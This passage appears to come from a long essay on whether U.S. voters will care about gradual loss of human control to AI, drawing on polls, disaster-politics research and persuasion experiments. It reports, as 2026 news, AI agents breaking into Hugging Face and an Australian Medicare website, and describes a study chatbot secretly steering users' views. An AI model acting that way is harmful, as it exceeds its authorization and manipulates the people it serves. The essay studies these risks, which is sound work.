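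That leaves about 2 percent of all voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. They are roughly 7 percent of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73 percent, between 5 and 6 percent put AI in their top two, or about 4 percent of all voters. Rounding makes both subgroup figures rough, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than everyone else to prioritize AI.

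Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. Many people may also not have thought about extinction until the pollster mentioned it, and may have answered with a passing impression. Converse found such answers common on much more familiar subjects in the 1950s. People may also believe in the danger but see no candidate who could do anything about it.

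### Support for slowing or banning advanced AI

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but fewer want it to stop. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four choices, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down the development of powerful AI systems, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS also found that most people wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

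Support for a pause is higher when polls do not offer slower development as an answer. In the POLITICO poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Fifty-eight percent of people who voted for Harris in 2024 supported a pause, as did 44 percent of people who voted for Trump. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents favored an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. Nearly three-quarters also favored slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents evidently supported both.

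*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed analysis of who supports slowing AI down or banning certain advanced AI. It uses the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, in which 1,099 American adults rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support was 4.79 for slowing AI down and 4.71 for bans on AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Both averages are moderately above the midpoint of 4.

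Bullock and colleagues then estimated how well trust and perceived risk predict these views, accounting for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), for a one-standard-deviation increase in each predictor.

| Predictor | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
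|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk matters most by far. Two otherwise similar people who differ by 1.6 points on the seven-point risk scale would differ by almost 1 point in their support for bans. The same relative difference in trust in government corresponds to a difference of only about 0.2 points. Demographics and exposure to AI together explained 6 to 8 percent of the variation in people's answers. Adding trust raised that to between 20 and 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent.

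However, the risk scale is mostly about harm in general. It averages four statements about human extinction and harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations, and none is about losing control. People agreed most that AI might harm future generations (5.07) and least that it was likely to cause extinction (3.86). The survey also measured everything at once, so a general dislike of AI may have led some people to agree both that it was dangerous and that the government should ban it.

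The result for trust in government partly reflects whether people think regulation would work, because two of the three questions behind that measure are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On the one question directly about trust, people who trusted governments more were somewhat less likely to support slowing AI down, before controlling for other factors.

In their December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support regulating it. Trust in government and trust in technology firms made no clear difference. In their conjoint experiment, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of who would do the regulating, or of whether the rules would be national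 or international. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

Americans in that experiment had no clear preference between national and international rules. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing a gradual loss of control would take international coordination, so people who want safety do not necessarily want what they recommend.

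### Messages about AI risk

Critics of the focus on extinction risk often argue that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

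Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence that one fear does not simply replace the other. But respondents could express concern about both without giving anything up, while a legislature with time for one AI bill or a newspaper with space for one article has to choose. The experiments did not test whether talk of extinction affects those choices.

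They also measured concern rather than votes, and raising concern may not change much else, as in Zhang and Menon's experiment with forecasts of transformative AI. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a message about losing control to AI changes how people vote.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

Real events may affect public opinion more than headlines in an experiment do. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of the event at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials or companies to manage the story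 first.

Birkland found that events matter most when organized groups are ready to use them. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 helped environmental groups and their allies in Congress end a long deadlock over oil pollution law, and Congress passed a new act the following year. Hurricanes often did more damage but led to less debate about changing policy, because no comparable movement was pushing for change.

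Public attention to a problem usually fades after the initial alarm. The economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, experts know about a problem but the public takes little interest. Dramatic events then cause alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem. In the third stage, people realize how much money and sacrifice a solution would require, often because many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the problem receives only occasional attention, though usually more than it did before the cycle began.

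Downs says this happens to problems that hurt only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. AI in 2026 fits the first two conditions fairly well, but the public doesn't share the optimism of his second stage. RealClearPolling cites a January Fox News poll in which only 36 percent thought the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39 percent in 2023.

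The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suggests that an event can change opinion without being a disaster. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as prominent AI researchers' public warnings of extinction, which had begun by mid-2023. The surveys also covered only officials, who have more reason than most voters to think about regulation.

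### After the incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 seemed capable of focusing attention on the risk of losing control to AI, since both involved AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 24, Australian time, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

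Three pollsters asked Americans much the same question before and after at least one of the incidents.

| Question | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65%, May 29–June 1 | 63%, July 25–27 |
| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March | 53%, September 24–27 |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5%, July | 1%, August and September |

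The first two measures fell slightly and the third rose slightly, and all three changes are small enough to be due to chance. With samples of about 1,200, the margin of error for a change in Quinnipiac's result is at least 4 points. A ten-point jump in general concern is therefore very unlikely, but the polls could have missed a rise of two or three points.

The YouGov comparison is a weak test by itself, because the July poll came so soon after the break-in that many people may not have heard of it. Among Republicans, the figure also fell from 66 percent in the earlier poll (YouGov, 2026) to 56 percent in July, when it should have risen if the break-in had alarmed the public. Some of that drop may be chance, since party subgroups are small.

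Other polls on the pace of AI fit this picture once their answer options are taken into account. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, with 16 percent not sure. AP-NORC found 64 percent in September, with almost nobody lacking an opinion. In a spring YouGov poll where the three answers also added up to 100 percent, 71 percent said "too fast." YouGov also found 65 percent at about the same time with different answer options, so the difference between 71 and 64 percent may reflect the options rather than a fall in concern.

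Concern about AI had been growing well before July. Quinnipiac's 55 percent in March was 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose after March 2025. McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes growing concern among young adults by June 2026, much of it about jobs. Anyone who saw only the high figures from September might think the incidents caused a change that had mostly happened before them.

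The incidents were also poor focusing events by Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but ordinary people suffered little visible harm. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. People also did not all learn of the breach at the same time, since he complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Few Americans had reason to follow either a dispute over an Australian government website or an attack on a platform used mainly by software developers.

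Even a clear rise in September would have been hard to attribute to the incidents, because that month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for slower AI development and President Trump argued against a slowdown. Those calls may not have persuaded everyone, since 26 percent of people in the POLITICO poll thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were marketing their products, while about half thought they meant it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in those leaders.

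Jain expects opinion to move quickly once harm becomes real, and compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The comparison is limited because by then the parties had been on opposite sides of abortion for decades and both sides had large organizations, so angry voters knew whom to vote against. If an AI disaster had happened in 2026, most voters could not have said which party would handle AI better.

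Australia would have been a better place to look for a reaction, because the agent had entered a system that nearly every Australian relies on. But no pollster appears to have asked Australians the same question about AI shortly before and after they learned of the breach.

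## What would make gradual loss of control decide votes

A gradual loss of control to AI would change a person's vote only if they noticed a change, connected it to AI, held elected officials responsible, saw a difference between the candidates, believed that a remedy existed, and cared more about the change than about the issues that favored the other candidate. Many voters in Festus, Missouri, probably met all six conditions in April 2026, when they voted out council members who had supported a large data center. They knew about the project and who had backed it, and a new council could oppose the next one. Voters would have much less information of this kind about a slow transfer of decisions to AI.

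### Noticing a change and connecting it to AI

People can get used to a slow change within a few years. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016 to measure how often people in each American county mentioned the weather. Unusual cold led to more comments, but the effect disappeared in counties that had had similar cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

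People did not seem to mind extreme temperatures any less after five to ten years of exposure, as their posts on other subjects still became gloomier. Moore and colleagues then applied the same shifting standard to a high-emissions climate projection. The United States would warm a great deal over the century, yet the weather would seem cooler than normal in about 26 percent of years.

In the same way, a bank customer in 2027 might resent that no employee can overrule the system that refused a loan, but by 2033 might see this as normal. The comparison with weather may even be too optimistic, because handing decisions to AI would often make life easier. Voters would have little to complain about in the stage Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence while the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve.

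But the change may not be smooth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress. A failed rollout or a long strike would give people a chance to notice how much had already changed.

The way researchers present a trend also affects whether people notice it. In experiments with 799 people, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) compared continuous data, such as average temperatures, with yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each winter. The trends were equivalent, but people who saw the yes-or-no data thought climate change had a larger impact. The average person in that group rated the impact higher than roughly 66 percent of the people who saw continuous data. The yes-or-no data seem to create the illusion of a sudden shift. A city could similarly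 publish a yearly list of the kinds of decisions its employees still make, instead of the percentage it has automated.

Voters who notice a change may still blame something else, as many workers exposed to robots seem to have blamed foreigners. AI is in the news far more than robots were, so people may connect it with their troubles more readily, sometimes wrongly. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes an event after the midterms where the Democratic communications adviser Andrew Mamo said that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was spinning faster and "less and less in their control." This is one adviser's impression, but it is close to a complaint about gradual loss of control, and it gives a politician no particular decision to reverse.

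### Officials, candidates and remedies

Companies would make many of the decisions that led to a loss of control, and voters can't remove a company's managers. Even when a government makes the decision, it may be hard to tell who is responsible. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that accountability for failed policies could weaken when it is unclear whether a person or a machine made the final decision. Suppose an automated system wrongly cuts off disability payments. The governor blames the company that supplied it, the company blames the agency's settings, and the agency says a caseworker approved every case, though the caseworker spent only four seconds on each. A legislature could make blame easier to assign by requiring a named official to answer for each system.

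Replacing the governor might not help if the challenger would run the agency the same way. Both parties have similar reasons to delegate decisions to AI, since it can save money and other states and countries are doing it. In 2026, most people already saw little difference between the parties on AI.

It is also hard for a candidate to offer a convincing remedy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the limits would give up real benefits, and the larger those benefits, the more reason companies would have to evade the limits.

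Gradual loss of control may be able to decide votes even if no candidate offers a complete solution. Candidates campaign on crime without promising to end it. A candidate could propose a partial measure that is easy to understand, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision. That right would preserve some control only if the reviewers had the time and authority to overturn the decision.

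Finally, the issue has to outweigh everything that draws the voter to the other candidate. At the event Mills describes, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in a post-election poll AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Yet respondents also put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on, so people can want the winner to act on an issue that didn't affect their vote.

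Gradual loss of control is particularly unlikely to meet this condition because its benefits come early and its worst harms come late. If AI made most people richer, voters might worry less about the economy and think more about other issues, but they would also have less reason to replace the government.

### Multiplying the shares

The table uses invented percentages to show how quickly these conditions reduce the number of votes at stake. To keep the table short, one row combines noticing a change with connecting it to AI, and another combines believing in a remedy with caring enough to switch candidates. Each percentage applies only to the people who met the condition in the row above.

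| Condition | Share who pass | Share of all voters left | Final result if this share were 10 points higher | Final result if everyone passed this condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a change and connect it to AI | 50% | 50% | 0.36% | 0.6% |
| See a difference between the candidates | 30% | 15% | 0.40% | 1.0% |
| Hold officials responsible | 40% | 6% | 0.38% | 0.75% |
| Believe in a remedy and would switch | 5% | 0.3% | 0.90% | 6.0% |

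Multiplying the four shares gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent of voters. Doubling any share doubles the result, but adding 10 percentage points raises it most when added to willingness to switch, because that share is the smallest. Even if every voter noticed the change, saw a difference between the candidates and blamed officials, only 5 percent would switch.

The share who would switch may also be the hardest to raise, since it would have to triple to go from 5 to 15 percent. Candidates can make it clear much faster that they differ. On civil rights, the share of Americans who named one party as more likely to ensure fair treatment rose by about 23 points between 1962 and 1964. If the share who see a difference between the candidates rose that much in this example, from 30 to 53 percent, the result would increase from 0.3 to about 0.5 percent.

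None of these shares comes from a survey, and errors in them multiply. The result would be about 0.02 percent if each true share were half as large, and 4.8 percent if each were twice as large. The example is useful for comparing the conditions, but not for predicting an election.

If 0.3 percent of voters switched in the same direction, the margin would shift by 0.6 points. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 900 people would switch and the margin would change by 1,800 votes. In the 2016 presidential election, a 0.6-point shift against Trump would have changed the result in Michigan but not in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania. The shift would be only 0.3 points if a quarter of the switchers went the other way, or if they all stayed home instead of voting for the opponent.

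### Five routes to salience

Several kinds of events and campaigns could help draw voters' attention to a gradual loss of control. They would lead voters to demand different things, some of which would do little to keep people in control.

A visible accident would help people notice a problem and connect it to AI. It would probably have more effect if it came shortly before a vote and voters had an acceptable party to turn to, as the elections after Fukushima suggest. Voters would most likely demand punishment for the company responsible and tests to prevent the same failure. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, for example, the public would want companies to contain their agents better.

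Better containment would not stop a gradual handover to systems that do what their users ask. Some accidents could even speed it up. For example, people might demand more automation after a plane crash caused by a tired air traffic controller. An accident would do more to preserve human control if Congress created a permanent agency in response, since the agency could later turn to slower problems.

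Data centers and jobs can stand in for AI because people already notice them. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance, so some of the opposition involved power and control. But local ballot measures like those of November 2026 can only block a building or set conditions for it. Enough of these measures could slow AI by making computing power scarcer, though they would not affect the decisions that existing systems make.

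Worry about jobs could lead voters to demand income support or protection for their jobs. Income support could weaken citizens politically, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Governments that rely on their citizens' taxes have a reason to listen to them. A government that was funded by AI profits and paid its citizens an allowance would have less reason to listen, and its citizens would depend on it for their income. Some governments funded by oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens.

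Keeping people in their jobs would address loss of control more directly, if they kept the power to make decisions. But unions would probably fight hardest for the jobs with the most members, which may not be the jobs with the most authority. A rule that saved 50,000 truck drivers' jobs would preserve less human control than one that kept a few thousand judges and benefits officers in charge of their cases.

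An organized minority could influence politicians before most voters notice a problem. Its members would already care enough to switch candidates, and its staff could follow technical decisions for them. Interest groups on guns and the environment already list important votes in Congress, and *Newsweek* published a scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI before the midterms. A scorecard can combine many small decisions into one record that voters can use to reward or punish a lawmaker. The group could also demand rules that preserve human control, such as a ban on automated systems that no official has the power to overrule.

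Its main difficulty would be its small size. List and Sturm found signs that governors courted environmentalists only in the states with the largest environmental group memberships, and the 0.3 percent in the example is close to the share in Mississippi, which had the smallest membership. AI companies and people who had come to rely on AI could also organize against it.

A political party that took up the issue would have more power to carry out its promises. Voters would see a difference between the candidates, and winning could lead to national laws and international agreements. But the party would probably choose demands that suited its existing supporters. Democrats might emphasize workers and the environment, while Republicans might emphasize children, and either could win without limiting what AI systems decide. The party might also give way once in office, as Sweden's Centre Party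 did on nuclear power.

Several of the six conditions don't apply to ballot measures. People voting on a specific rule don't have to compare candidates, blame an official or care more about AI than about prices. There is some evidence that they will vote to prevent future harm. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that American ballot measures on preventing disasters were as likely to pass as other measures.

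A state measure guaranteeing that a person decides who gets parole or loses benefits would address loss of control more directly than a vote on zoning. But it would cover only one state and a few kinds of decisions, and early support can fade during an expensive campaign, as it did in California's vote on food labels. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it could leave governments more exposed to harmful cultural changes as AI increasingly shapes culture.

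An organized minority and state ballot measures look like the most practical routes for now, because neither requires a large share of the country to treat AI as its top issue. They could establish rules that a party might later adopt nationally. An accident might lead to a national law sooner, but nobody can plan one, and the law would probably focus on whatever had just gone wrong.

### Objections to relying on voters

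Voters may not care about a gradual loss of control until it is too late to reverse. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of damage. If voters behave the same way with AI, politicians will win more votes by compensating people for a loss of control than by preventing it.

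Gilens and colleagues argue that voters do want disaster prevention. In their surveys, 69 percent of Americans preferred preventing disasters and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Majorities supported spending more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief.

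Both studies can be right, because relief follows an event in the news, while few people learn who paid for a flood wall that held. If that explains the difference, politicians could win votes for prevention by publicizing it. But people know what a flood is, and nobody has seen a country lose control to AI, so support for preventing it may be weaker and easier for opponents to undermine.

Delay could also make voting less effective. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, officials would have less reason to respect election results or keep elections meaningful. A late reaction from voters would be more useful if earlier laws had kept the change reversible, for instance by requiring agencies to keep enough trained staff to work without AI.

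If AI became a more prominent issue, it could also become a more partisan one, like climate change, which is now among the most polarized issues in American politics. Political disagreement can stop a nuclear plant because the plant needs official permission, but companies can deploy most AI systems without it. If Congress couldn't agree on rules, the gradual handover of control to AI would therefore continue.

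But an issue can become important to voters without dividing the parties. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the *Newsweek* event that the data center votes differed little between Democratic and Republican areas. Those votes involved no candidates, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a race between two parties, but they suggest that people can act on a worry about technology before party leaders tell them what to think.

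Public pressure may also produce poor rules, because voters respond most to what they can picture. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not an existential risk. Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, argued against regulating AI one issue at a time and wanted a federal agency that could evaluate systems before companies deploy them. A broad law would suit a gradual loss of control better than a series of narrow ones, but voters would find it harder to understand and more industries would have a reason to oppose it.

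Expert regulators handling AI out of public view might avoid some of these problems. They could act before ordinary people noticed a change, and their priorities would not have to follow the news. This is a good reason to leave technical details to them. But politicians control regulators' powers and budgets, and Culpepper's research suggests that business usually wins when the public isn't watching. Regulators may also come to depend on AI to check AI, so somebody would have to watch for a loss of control among them too.

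Voters could instead insist on the goal and let experts work out the rules. Their insistence would matter most when a legislature was creating an agency or an industry was trying to weaken one, so AI would not have to be a leading issue in every election.

### AI's influence on voters

AI itself may influence what voters think and care about. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to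 politics, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

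When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Talking to AI also changed how much real money people gave. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

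Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ordinary use of a chatbot seems to have much less effect than these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open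 conversation moved it by 21.

The two studies are compatible. AI can be very persuasive when someone sits through an argument with it, but people seldom do that unless a researcher pays them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, but an advertisement can reach people who don't want to discuss politics. Simon (2026) likewise thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of such influence so far in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. A large effect would probably be visible by now, but a small or well-hidden one might not be.

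These results make it unlikely that chatbots could soon talk most voters out of worrying about AI. They are weaker evidence about salience, because both studies measured which side people took on a policy rather than how much the policy mattered to their vote. An assistant that summarizes the news could make an issue less salient by leaving it out, without arguing for anything.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build AI models could decide which positions the models argue for. Few issues affect those companies more directly than AI regulation. Even a 1-point shift in national opinion would involve more people than the 0.3 percent in the example, though most of those people would not change their vote.

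Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them can make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found this in tests on 60 British policy issues where AI had already proved persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson about AI also helped. But neither would tell people what an assistant had left out. To detect omissions, outside researchers would have to compare what many users see over a long period. Kulveit and colleagues recommend monitoring AI systems' influence on their users, which could include tracking how often assistants bring up AI policy.
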